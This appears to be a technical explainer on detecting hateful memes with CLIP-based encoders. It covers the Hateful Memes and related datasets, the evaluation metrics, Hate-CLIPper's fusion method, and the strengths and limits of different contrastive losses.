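# Contrastive learning of hate-aware representations on CLIP-style encoders, and its limits for harmful content

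## Hateful memes, the datasets and CLIP

A hateful meme is a picture with a short text laid over it that attacks people for their religion, race, sex or a similar characteristic. Social media platforms carry too many memes for moderators to look at each one, so researchers train classifiers to score how hateful a meme is from its picture and text. Many of these classifiers build on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, one for images and one for text. Both networks are encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. They are trained to give similar inputs nearby embeddings.

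CLIP learned similarity from pictures and their captions, without hate labels. Two memes can share a picture and a topic while only one of them is hateful. In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed RGCL, a method that uses hate labels to train a small network on top of CLIP so that hateful and benign memes move apart. The aim is a "hate-aware" representation, an embedding in which distance reflects whether the content is hateful as well as what it is about. How far the gains carry over to memes from another dataset is harder to settle, and the answer depends heavily on how people built the datasets and which score a paper reports.

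### Why memes are hard

A photo of a snail and the caption "Here comes our star striker" are each harmless alone, but together they mock a footballer for being slow. This meme is only unkind, but a hateful one can work the same way, with a nationality or religion in place of the striker. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a skunk and the line "love the way you smell today". A classifier that receives only the caption or only the photo has no evidence either way. Averaging two such classifiers doesn't help, since both would return "harmless".

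Other memes depend on knowledge that is in neither the image nor the text. *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes one that likens American news channels such as CNN to China, implying that the channels censor. A reader who knows nothing about Chinese censorship would miss the insult. Software also has to extract the words from the picture first, and it often gets them wrong on edited or low-quality images.

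The deciding detail can also be very small. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) assembled 9,895 memes whose label depends on a single word, symbol, gesture or mismatch, and recorded whether each cue is in the text, the image or both. Most of such a meme's content is context that harmless memes may share.

### How Hateful Memes came about

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI wanted a test that a classifier could not pass using only the text or only the image. Their fairly strict definition of hate speech covers direct or indirect attacks on people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, caste, sex, sexual orientation, disability or immigration status. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, a call for exclusion or segregation, or mockery of a hate crime. The definition excludes attacks on terrorist groups and insults to politicians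 that don't target such characteristics.

The team started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. In Phase 1, annotators from an outside company kept the memes with English text and removed those with other kinds of forbidden content, such as nudity or calls to violence. They also removed memes with slurs, because the text alone would be enough to classify them. That left about 46,000 candidates. For each one, an annotator searched Getty Images' stock library for a picture that could replace the original without changing the meme's meaning or intent, and discarded the meme if there was none.

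In Phase 2, the annotators rebuilt each surviving meme by laying its text over the stock picture, mainly for licensing reasons. Rebuilding the memes also recorded their exact wording, which avoids errors in text extraction, and removed traces of the tool or page that the pictures came from. However, the memes in the dataset are reconstructions that nobody ever posted in that form.

In phase 3, a different set of annotators rated each new meme as 1 (definitely hateful), 2 (not sure) or 3 (definitely not hateful). The number of raters is unclear, because the paper gives it as three in one place and five in another. Its example of a severe disagreement, two votes of 1 and three votes of 3, requires five. Where the raters broadly agreed, the majority decided the label. An expert decided the cases of severe disagreement, and the team discarded a meme if the experts disagreed too. Each remaining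 meme got a single label, hateful or not hateful.

In Phase 4, annotators looked for benign confounders for each meme labelled "hateful". Kiela and colleagues define a benign confounder as a minimal replacement of the image or text that flips the label to not hateful. For the snail meme, an image confounder would keep "Here comes our star striker" and put it over a photo of a player at full sprint. A text confounder would keep the snail and change the caption to "Found this one in the garden after the rain". The original caption and the snail image would then each appear once with each label, so a classifier that relies on either one alone must get at least one of the memes wrong.

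The search for confounders was also used to classify the hateful memes. If no change of text could make a meme harmless, its image was hateful by itself. If no replacement image could make it harmless, it is less certain that the text was hateful by itself, because a suitable image may not have existed. When only one part of a meme was hateful by itself, that part was nearly always the text.

Further filtering left exactly 10,000 memes, each of which took an average of 27 minutes of annotators' time. (Some later papers give about 12,000, because a competition added another test set.) The team set aside 5% for development and 10% for testing. By the stated percentages, the 1,000 test memes comprise 400 that are hateful only when image and text are combined, 100 that are hateful in the image or text alone, 200 image confounders, 200 text confounders and 100 unrelated harmless memes. Half of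 the test set is therefore hateful, compared with 36% of the training set (3,050 of 8,500 memes).

People do not agree perfectly on these labels. Agreement between raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When new annotators labelled the test set, they matched the official labels 84.7% of the time. These annotators were trained but were not experts, so the figure is a reference point more than an upper limit on accuracy. Still, people surely make some of the same errors that classifiers make on this dataset.

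### The six datasets

Five other datasets recur in work on hate-aware representations. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) extended the COVID-19 collection HarMeme with a companion on American politics and renamed the original Harm-C, though most later papers still call it HarMeme. *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrideMM. MAMI comes from a 2022 shared task on misogyny, and MultiOFF is a small collection from 2020. These five and Hateful Memes all appear in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends RGCL to language models that also accept images.

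| Dataset | Source of the memes | Subject | Positive label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Rebuilt from US social media posts with stock photos | General | Hateful: attacks people for a protected characteristic | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| HarMeme (Harm-C) | Google Images, public social media pages | COVID-19 | Harmful to a person, organisation, community or society | 3,013 | 354 |
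| Harm-P | Google Images, public social media pages | US politics | Harmful, as in HarMeme | 3,020 | 355 |
| MAMI | Twitter, Reddit, meme sites, anti-women forums | Women | Misogynous | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| MultiOFF | Reddit, Facebook, Twitter, Instagram | 2016 US presidential election | Offensive | 445 | 149 |
| PrideMM | Facebook, Twitter, Reddit | LGBTQ+ movement | Hateful | about 4,300 | 507 |

Shah and colleagues use 85% of PrideMM's 5,063 images for training, or about 4,300. The 2025 paper by Mei and colleagues lists all 5,063 as training data, which looks like a mistake.

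HarMeme's positive label, "harmful", is much broader than "hateful". Pramanick and colleagues count defamation and damage to someone's public image as harm, and the target can be anyone or anything, including a company or a politician. Every hateful meme is harmful by this definition, but the meme about CNN and China is harmful without being hateful or even offensive. Their annotators labelled each meme very harmful, partially harmful or harmless, and later work merges the first two into one positive class. In HarMeme that class has 1,249 memes, of which 1,036 (83%) are only partially harmful; in Harm-P the proportion is 85%. A classifier that does well on HarMeme has therefore mostly learned to tell mild mockery of public figures and institutions from jokes about the pandemic. The difference between these definitions is one possible explanation for why detectors perform poorly on a new dataset.

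Annotators needed practice to apply the definition consistently. In a trial on 200 memes, kappa for the three levels was about 0.3, and it reached 0.695 only in the final round. The PrideMM guidelines define hate differently, and annotators had to separate it from strong disagreement with the LGBTQ+ movement that avoids offensive language. PrideMM also includes posters and infographics, so some of its images are not memes in the strict sense.

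### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a classifier gives three hateful memes the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two benign memes the scores 0.7 and 0.2.

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier correctly labels the hateful memes scored 0.9 and 0.6 and the benign one scored 0.2, so its accuracy is three out of five, or 60%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random hateful meme scores above a random benign one. The three hateful and two benign memes here form six pairs. The hateful meme at 0.9 scores above both benign memes, while those at 0.6 and 0.3 score above only the benign one at 0.2. The hateful meme therefore scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 66.7. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

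Accuracy can fall while AUROC stays the same. For example, halving all five scores preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 66.7. But every score is now below 0.5, so the classifier labels every meme benign and accuracy falls to 40%. Low accuracy with a decent AUROC usually means that the classifier ranks memes sensibly but its threshold is in the wrong place.

F1 looks at one class at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the flagged memes really are hateful) and recall (how many of the hateful memes get a flag), or equivalently

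$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the correct flags, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. In the original example the hateful class has TP = 2, FP = 1 and FN = 1, which gives 0.67. Treating "benign" as the class to find gives 0.50. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.58, and it gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

Papers often report "F1" without saying which version they mean, and the versions can differ greatly. Mei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on Harm-P without training it on memes, and report an accuracy of 52.4 and an F1 of 5.6. These figures match exactly if the model flagged six of the 355 memes as harmful, five of them correctly. So 5.6 must be the F1 of the harmful class alone, and the macro-F1 of the same predictions would be about 37. Shah and colleagues report macro-F1 for PrideMM, but the 2025 comparison by Mei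 and colleagues puts it in the same column as F1 scores that appear to be for the hateful class alone. Accuracy is therefore the safer figure to compare for PrideMM.

The same arithmetic shows that the published class counts for MultiOFF are almost certainly swapped. Both papers on RGCL list 91 offensive and 58 inoffensive memes in its test set. GPT-4o's accuracy there is 63.1, or 55 errors in 149 memes. If 91 memes were offensive, GPT-4o must have correctly flagged at least 36 of them, for an F1 of at least 56, but its reported F1 is 15.4. Both scores are possible if 58 memes were offensive.

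Accuracy should also be compared with the score a classifier would get by always giving the most common answer. That baseline is 50% on Hateful Memes and MAMI, whose test sets are balanced, and 65.0% on HarMeme, where 230 of the 354 test memes are harmless. On MultiOFF it is 61.1%, and the fine-tuned CLIP model in the 2025 comparison scored 62.4%. Sampling error is also large on the smaller test sets. An accuracy near 62% on MultiOFF's 149 test memes has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, and an accuracy near 87% on HarMeme's 354 has a margin of 3 or 4. A two-point gain on either dataset is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs on other datasets.

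The first baselines on Hateful Memes, from Kiela and colleagues, show how well the confounders worked. Classifiers that used only the image reached an AUROC of 54 to 58, barely better than guessing. A text-only classifier built on the language model BERT reached 69.0. The best system using both inputs reached 75.4, with an accuracy of 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for people. The text-only score is higher than the design might suggest, probably in part because some memes have text that is hateful by itself. It may also be because the test set has only 200 image confounders for 400 memes that are hateful in combination, so many of the hateful captions there have no benign version.

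### CLIP

An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions: 768 for the version of CLIP behind both RGCL and MemeCLIP. The usual measure of how close two embeddings are is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which depends on the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), for instance, have a similarity of 0.6.

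Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). In the version that RGCL and MemeCLIP use, the image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small square patches and processes them together. The text encoder is a transformer of the kind that language models use. Both encoders output a vector of the same length, so one can compare a picture directly with a sentence. During this training, each encoder processes only its own input, and the two vectors are combined only to compute the similarity score.

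Training works on batches. Take *N* pairs, write $u_i$ for the embedding of the *i*-th image and $v_j$ for that of the *j*-th caption, and compute all $N^2$ cosine similarities $s_{ij} = \text{sim}(u_i, v_j)$. The *N* similarities with $i = j$ belong to true pairs. All the rest belong to mismatches that arise simply because the pairs happen to be in the same batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

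The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image *i* among all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption *i* among all the images in the batch. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

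The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a single rival. With τ = 0.07, the starting value in training, the right caption gets a probability of 67%. With τ = 0.01, it gets more than 99%. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, but 1/τ is capped at 100, so τ can't fall below 0.01. The loss pushes each wrong caption away in proportion to its current probability, so at a low temperature nearly all of the push falls on the few wrong captions whose similarity to the image is close to that of the right one.

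CLIP's training loss falls when an image's embedding captures something that helps distinguish its caption from the others in the batch, such as objects, the place, the style of the photograph, a famous face or legible text. Whether the caption is kind or cruel matters only as far as it helps match the caption to its image.

To classify a meme, researchers usually feed the picture to the image encoder and the extracted text to the text encoder, merge the two vectors, and train a few small layers on the result. They tend to keep CLIP's own weights frozen, or unchanged, as Sharma and Patil still did in 2026. The inputs to the two encoders overlap, because the words of a meme are also part of its picture. On PrideMM, Shah and colleagues measured an AUROC of 80.5 both with CLIP's image encoder alone and with the text encoder added. They also point out that memes differ from CLIP's original training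 data, in which image and text mostly convey the same meaning. The point of a meme may depend on the two conveying different meanings.

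## Why CLIP places hateful and benign memes close together

Hostility rarely affects a CLIP embedding because CLIP only learns to pick out the right caption from those in a batch. If two memes with the same picture, one with a cruel text and one with a friendly text, were both among CLIP's 400 million training pairs, the chance that they would share a random batch of 32,768 would be about 1 in 12,000 in one pass through the data and about 1 in 380 over all 32 passes. The other captions in a typical batch are mostly about something else, so an embedding that captures topic, objects and wording is enough to rule them out.

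As a result, CLIP gives similar embeddings to images that people would describe in similar words. OpenAI's researchers ran into this when they searched for duplicate images among nearest neighbours in the embedding space, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* explains. Photos of different footballs, or of different flowers of the same species, had almost perfect similarity. Some true near-duplicates with fur or stripes had surprisingly low similarity because different algorithms had resized them. The team therefore trained a separate duplicate detector.

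### A meme and its two confounders

Take the snail meme again. Write *u* for the embedding of the snail photo and *v* for that of "Here comes our star striker", both scaled to length 1. The simplest way to represent the whole meme is concatenation, which puts the two vectors end to end. The similarity between two memes is then the average of their picture similarity and their text similarity:

$$\text{sim}\big([u,v],[u',v']\big)=\frac{\text{sim}(u,u')+\text{sim}(v,v')}{2}$$

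The image confounder keeps the original unkind meme's caption, so its text similarity to the original is 1. The text confounder keeps the photo, so its image similarity is 1. Suppose any two different photos have a similarity of 0.6, and any two different captions do too. Each confounder's average similarity to the original is then 0.8. Another meme that mocks someone with a different photo and caption averages only 0.6, so the original's two closest neighbours are both harmless.

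Annotators built these confounders on purpose, so Hateful Memes has more of them than a random sample of memes would. But ordinary memes pose a similar problem, because people reuse popular pictures with many different texts. Sharma and Patil add that an embedding of a whole image or text can blur the small detail that decides the label.

### Evidence that CLIP's embeddings contain information about hate

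CLIP's embeddings carry some of the information a hate classifier needs. OpenAI's team trained a linear head on frozen image embeddings from Hateful Memes. This head is a logistic-regression layer that draws one fixed boundary between the classes. It reached an AUROC of 77.3 on the development set, while the best of 56 other models tested this way reached 58.6. The classifier had no separate copy of the text, so the image encoder must have picked up some of the words in the picture. CLIP reached 63.3 without any training on memes, by comparing each image with text descriptions of the two classes.

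Mei and colleagues report a test-set score of 79.8 for a plain CLIP baseline. They do not describe how they trained it, but Kumar and Nandakumar (2022) got almost the same score, 79.9, in *Hate-CLIPper* with a small classifier on concatenated image and text embeddings. Part of these scores may come from topic and wording alone, since some groups and phrases appear more often in hateful memes than in benign ones.

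The choice of classifier matters a lot. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) averaged CLIP's image and text embeddings, added a single linear layer and got an AUROC of 49 on the development set, no better than guessing. With trainable layers and a gate that sets how much weight image and text get for each meme, it reached 66. The 49 shouldn't be attributed to CLIP's embeddings, because averaging forces the linear layer to use the same weights for both inputs. The paper also used a smaller version of CLIP and flipped training images at random, which mirrors the words in them.

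### Searching for hateful images with hateful text

*Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning* (González-Pizarro and Zannettou, 2022) used CLIP to search for antisemitic and Islamophobic images without training it on such images. The dataset contained 66 million posts and 5.8 million images from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, from July 2016 to December 2017.

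The researchers first ran the posts through Google's Perspective API, which scores toxicity, and kept the toxic ones that mentioned Jews or Muslims. They split these posts into sentences and kept the 4,582 phrases that appeared at least five times. Two of them labelled the phrases by hand and settled on 420 hateful ones, 326 antisemitic and 94 Islamophobic. The team then computed the cosine similarity between each hateful phrase and every image. To choose a similarity threshold, they labelled 2,000 images for ten of the phrases and found that 0.3 worked best.

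About 92,000 images had a similarity of 0.3 or more with at least one phrase. In a random sample of 2,000 of them, 27.6% were antisemitic or Islamophobic. Requiring a match with at least ten phrases raised that share to 54% and left about 21,000 images.

On all the labelled images, the ten-phrase rule had an accuracy of 81%, a precision of 0.54, a recall of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.54. That accuracy is only slightly better than the 78% a classifier would get by never flagging anything, since about 78% of the images were not hateful. The researchers also chose the rule using half of the same images, which may have inflated its scores. Still, it had higher precision and F1 than a detector trained on Hateful Memes, which scored 0.37 and 0.46. That detector had a higher recall, 0.61, and had not been built for 4chan images.

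The errors fit the idea that CLIP mostly matches topics. One of the ten most shared images labeled Islamophobic was a harmless comparison of Americans and Europeans that contained the word "Muhammad". Another match linked a phrase about Muslims to a picture of a Muslim dressed as a terrorist, which González-Pizarro and Zannettou attribute to bias in CLIP. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the query. Long queries returned many false matches, so they dropped phrases of more than seven words. Screenshots full of text caused many of the remaining errors.

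### Hate-CLIPper

Kumar and Nandakumar believed that CLIP's embeddings contain enough information to identify hateful memes, and that classifiers fail because they combine image and text badly. Their system, Hate-CLIPper, freezes both encoders and passes each embedding through its own trainable projection layer, which outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers. The projections adapt the embeddings to memes, whose image and text often disagree. Training one layer per encoder is also safer than retraining all of CLIP on 8,500 examples.

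Call the projected image vector *p* and the projected text vector *q*. Hate-CLIPper multiplies every entry of *p* by every entry of *q*, which gives the feature interaction matrix:

$$R = p\,q^{\top}, \qquad R_{jk} = p_j\,q_k$$

For example, if *p* = (2, −1) and *q* = (3, 1), the first row of the matrix is (6, 2) and the second is (−3, −1). The full-size matrix has more than a million entries. A neural network takes these entries as input and outputs the probability that the meme is hateful. Its first layer alone has over a billion weights.

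A version that takes much less computation keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, the element-wise product of *p* and *q*. In the example this is (6, −1). Its sum, 5, is the dot product of the two vectors, which measures how well image and text match overall. Keeping the products separate lets the classifier use a match in one dimension and a mismatch in another.

Multiplying the image and text embeddings helps because the effect of a picture can depend on the text. "Love the way you smell today" is an insult over a skunk and a compliment over a rose. "You will never smell like this" is an insult over the rose and harmless over the skunk. A linear head on concatenated embeddings gives each meme a picture score plus a text score. Together, the two insults contain the same pictures and captions as the two harmless memes, so both pairs have the same total score and the head can't rank both insults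 above both harmless memes.

Multiplying a picture value by a text value can separate the insults from the harmless memes. If the picture value is +1 for the skunk and −1 for the rose, and the text value is +1 for the first caption and −1 for the second, the product is +1 for both insults and −1 for both harmless memes.

Kumar and Nandakumar compared ways of combining the two embeddings on the Hateful Memes test set, including the attention-based method from MOMENTA:

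| Combination | AUROC, one hidden layer | AUROC, three hidden layers | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 79.9 | 83.7 | 3.9 to 6 million |
| Attention (MOMENTA) | 80.2 | 82.0 | 4.5 to 6.6 million |
| Full matrix | 85.1 | 82.7 | 1.1 billion |
| Diagonal only | 85.5 | 85.8 | 2.9 to 5 million |

The diagonal beats concatenation by 5.6 points with one hidden layer, but by only 2.1 with three. A deeper network can evidently learn much of the interaction from concatenated embeddings, while multiplication provides it directly. The remaining advantage is probably real but modest, since the best diagonal version also leads the best concatenated one by 2.5 points on the development set.

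This pattern doesn't hold on every dataset, though. On a dataset of propaganda memes, the full matrix beat concatenation by about 1.5 points of F1, but the diagonal did not. On Tamil memes written in Latin script, all three did equally well. Kumar and Nandakumar suspect that CLIP was never trained on such text, which left the image and text embeddings poorly aligned. Alignment seems to matter in English too, since replacing CLIP with separately trained encoders gave an AUROC below 59. Unfreezing CLIP's encoders also lowered the AUROC, to below 63.

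Kumar and Nandakumar point out that Hate-CLIPper's AUROC of 85.8 exceeds the human AUROC of 82.65. But AUROC rewards finely graded scores, which people don't usually give. Mei and colleagues' reproduction of Hate-CLIPper reached 76.0% accuracy, well below the 84.7% that Kiela and colleagues measured for people.

Even with better fusion alone, a confounder can remain closer to the original hateful meme than another hateful meme is. For the full matrix, the similarity between two memes is the product of their picture similarity and their text similarity. With the values from the snail example, a confounder has a similarity of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 to the original, and a different hateful meme has 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both similarities are lower than under concatenation, but the confounder is still closer.

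Training can change these distances, but Hate-CLIPper's loss doesn't ask for any particular ones. It is the ordinary cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[y\log\hat{y}+(1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\big]$$

where *y* is 1 for a hateful meme and 0 for a benign one, and ŷ is the predicted probability of hate. The loss scores one meme at a time, with no term that compares two memes.

### Information and distance

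An embedding can contain the information needed to recognise hate even when hateful and benign memes lie close together. Suppose an embedding consists of a topic vector of length 1 and one extra number, +0.1 for hateful memes and −0.1 for benign ones. A linear head that uses only the extra number labels every meme correctly. However, a hateful and a benign meme on exactly the same topic have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while two hateful memes whose topic vectors have a similarity of 0.9 have an overall similarity of only 0.90. A KNN classifier, which labels a meme by a vote of its nearest labelled neighbours, could easily mislabel a hateful meme whose nearest neighbours are benign memes on the same topic.

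If the last number were ±1 instead, the first similarity would fall to 0 and the second would rise to 0.95. The embedding would contain the same information, but distance would now reflect it.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found a gap of this kind in CLIP itself. The researchers paired each computer-generated image of two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle, with its correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP placed the image closer to the correct caption in only 50% to 58% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

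They then trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings to predict the colour or other attribute of a given object, and tested them on combinations that were not in the training data. Accuracy was 95% to 99% for images and 99% or more for texts, so the embeddings contained information about which colour belonged to which object. Multiplying the text embeddings by a single trained matrix, with both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy in choosing the correct caption to between 94% and 97%. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's objective does not reward aligning this information between image and text, because matching captions rarely depends on it. Hostility is much harder to define than colour, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it CLIP records.

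Plots of embeddings can mislead for the same reason. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model on Arabic memes and trained a logistic regression on its embeddings. The regression labelled 79% of 500 memes correctly, compared with 62% for always answering "not hateful". But in a two-dimensional plot, the hateful and benign memes were thoroughly mixed. Such a plot discards most of the embedding's 2,560 dimensions and can easily lose the direction that separates the classes.

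Hate-CLIPper also places some hateful memes close to their benign confounders, even though its classifier scores them differently. Mei and colleagues show three hateful memes that it missed, whose embeddings had similarities of 0.70 to 0.91 with those of their confounders. It gave the hateful memes probabilities of 0.454, 0.038 and 0.385, all below the threshold of 0.5, but each still scored higher than both of its confounders, none of which scored above 0.005. These failures are hand-picked, and distance in Hate-CLIPper's embedding space is still useful overall. A KNN classifier on the same embeddings reaches an AUROC of 84.6 on the Hateful Memes test set, compared with 85.5 for Hate-CLIPper's usual classifier.

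## What a contrastive loss can contrast: captions, altered copies or labels

A contrastive loss is a training objective that raises the similarity between one example, the anchor, and chosen partners called positives, and lowers the anchor's similarity to other examples called negatives. Papers on hateful memes choose positives and negatives in very different ways, and several of their contrastive objectives never use the hate labels.

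A batch of four memes shows the difference. Two are unkind and stand in for hateful memes: the snail captioned "Here comes our star striker" and the skunk captioned "Love the way you smell today". The other two are benign confounders, which put the same captions over a sprinting footballer and a rose.

| What the loss contrasts | Anchor | Positive | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and captions | Snail photo | Its own caption | The captions of the other three memes |
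| Altered copies | Snail meme | A slightly edited copy of the snail meme | The other three memes and their copies |
| Labels | Snail meme | Skunk meme | Sprinter and rose memes |

With concatenated embeddings and the similarities assumed earlier, the snail meme has a similarity of 0.8 to the sprinter meme and 0.6 to each of the other two. In a hate-aware space, the snail meme would have to be closer to the skunk meme than to the sprinter meme.

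### Matching images to captions

CLIP's own loss is of this kind, and GatedCLIP adds a simpler version of it on top of the frozen encoders. Guo and colleagues project each meme's image and text to two vectors of 128 numbers, $h_I$ and $h_T$, and add this term to the usual cross-entropy loss, with a weight of 0.01:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\text{sim}(h_I^i,h_T^i)\big)$$

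The term uses positive pairs but no negative pairs. It is zero when each image vector points in the same direction as the vector of its own text. It would also be zero if the network gave every image and text the same vector, and only the cross-entropy loss discourages that.

In the batch of four, the term moves both the snail photo and the sprinter photo towards the striker caption, since the two memes share it. If the term reached zero, the vectors for both photos and the caption would point in the same direction. So would the embeddings of the two memes, because GatedCLIP computes them as weighted averages of the image and text vectors. The unkind meme and its confounder would then have a cosine similarity of 1, the worst possible result for a hate-aware space, which is meant to separate them. CLIP's full loss has trouble with this batch too. The striker caption appears twice, once as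 the right answer for the snail photo and once as a wrong one, so the right answer can never get a probability above 50%.

The skunk meme is also awkward because its insult depends on a clash between text and picture, and raising the similarity of their two vectors removes evidence of that clash. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their loss term assumes image and text should be similar whether or not the meme is hateful.

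The term probably did very little. The projected vectors have no negative entries, so their similarity can't fall below 0 and the weighted term can't add more than 0.01 to the total training loss, which fell from 0.66 to 0.49. Guo and colleagues don't report results for a version without the term, so there is no evidence that it contributed to GatedCLIP's AUROC of 66.

Khelili and Abdeli (2026), in *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, tested whether image and text are less similar in hateful memes than in others, which could make low similarity a warning sign. On 3,500 Arabic memes, a multilingual version of CLIP gave a mean similarity of 0.236 for hateful memes and 0.238 for the rest. They also trained a detector that received this similarity as an extra input and compared words with parts of the picture. Its macro-F1 on 500 development memes was 0.688, compared with 0.734 for a simpler system,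 though they trained each only once. Similar averages could still hide a difference in some kinds of meme, and the multilingual CLIP may handle Arabic memes poorly. But many harmless jokes also depend on a mismatch between picture and text, so the result is not very surprising.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Multimodal Content Moderation from an Asymmetric Angle with Mixed-modality*, proposed a loss that works in the opposite direction. It compares an embedding of the whole post, $f_{VL}$, with embeddings of the image alone, $f_V$, and the text alone, $f_L$:

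$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\max\big(0,\text{sim}(f_{VL},f_V)\big)+\max\big(0,\text{sim}(f_{VL},f_L)\big)$$

The loss is zero once the joint embedding is at right angles to both of the others or points away from them. This is meant to leave room for meaning that arises only from the combination, such as the insult in the skunk meme. But the compliment in the rose meme also arises from a combination. Because the loss uses no labels, it pushes all four memes away from their parts in the same way.

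Some researchers nevertheless consider alignment essential. *TOT* (2023) describes a meme that is offensive because the words "mascot of the democratic party" refer to a slovenly donkey in the picture. A detector has to connect the two to recognize the insult. But the paper also shows misclassified memes and concludes that good alignment may be necessary but not sufficient. Connecting a phrase to the right part of a picture is also a different task from making the text and image embeddings similar. *Text or Image?* (2024) argues that current multimodal detectors mostly match words and images at a concrete level, while the link in hateful content is typically metaphorical.

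Even when an alignment term helps, weighting it too heavily can lower performance. In *CLARA* (2026), a detector for hateful videos, scores peaked at a contrastive weight of about 0.3 and fell at higher weights.

### Matching a meme to altered copies of itself

A second family of losses needs neither captions nor labels. Software makes a slightly edited copy of each example, and training pulls the example and its copy together. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the standard form. For an anchor with embedding $z_i$ and a copy with embedding $z_{i'}$, the loss is

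$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_{i'})/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator covers everything else in the batch, including the copy. As in CLIP's loss, the fraction is the probability of picking the right partner, and τ is the temperature.

Four memes and their copies make eight items, so the snail meme has one positive and six negatives. Suppose its similarity to its own copy is 0.95, every other copy is as similar to it as the original is, and τ is 0.1. The snail's copy then gets a probability of 64%. The sprinter meme and its copy get 28% together, the skunk pair 4% and the rose pair 4%. The loss pushes each negative away in proportion to its probability, so almost 80% of the push falls on the sprinter pair.

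This loss therefore separates an unkind meme from its confounder, even without labels. But it pushes the skunk meme away exactly as hard as the rose meme, so it spreads all the memes out without bringing the hateful ones together.

Ignoring labels matters less when there are many classes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares the label-free loss with a version whose negatives all come from other classes, and derives a limit on the difference that depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, about one in 1,000 random negatives shares the anchor's class, so removing those negatives changes little. With two equally common classes, such as hateful and benign, about half of the negatives share the anchor's class.

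The loss trains the encoder to keep a meme's embedding nearly the same after a small edit. This could help catch memes that users have altered to get past a filter. It could also make hateful memes harder to separate from benign confounders, which differ from them by only a small change. The edits used in training must therefore preserve the detail that determines the label, which is difficult when that detail is a single word or symbol, as in the memes that Sharma and Patil collected.

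In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) tested whether such training makes detectors more robust. They altered test memes from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI in nine simple ways that would not easily fool people. Their main detector was UNITER, which processes image and text together instead of in separate encoders. Across the nine alterations, its macro-F1 fell by an average of about 1% on Hateful Memes, 3% on MAMI and 10% on HarMeme.

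They then retrained UNITER with two countermeasures. One was a contrastive loss on edited copies, added to the cross-entropy loss. The other was adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the model's internal features during training. The table shows the average change in macro-F1 on altered memes, compared with UNITER without a countermeasure:

| Countermeasure | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | MAMI |
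|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | −0.1% | −1.4% | −7.8% |
| Adversarial training | +2.3% | +0.5% | −3.2% |
| Average of both models' predictions | +2.5% | +0.9% | −2.3% |

The contrastive loss on its own didn't help on any of the three datasets. Averaging the predictions of the model trained with it and the adversarially trained model worked slightly better than adversarial training alone, but averaging two models often helps regardless of their losses. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that MAMI's low image quality explains the poor results on that dataset.

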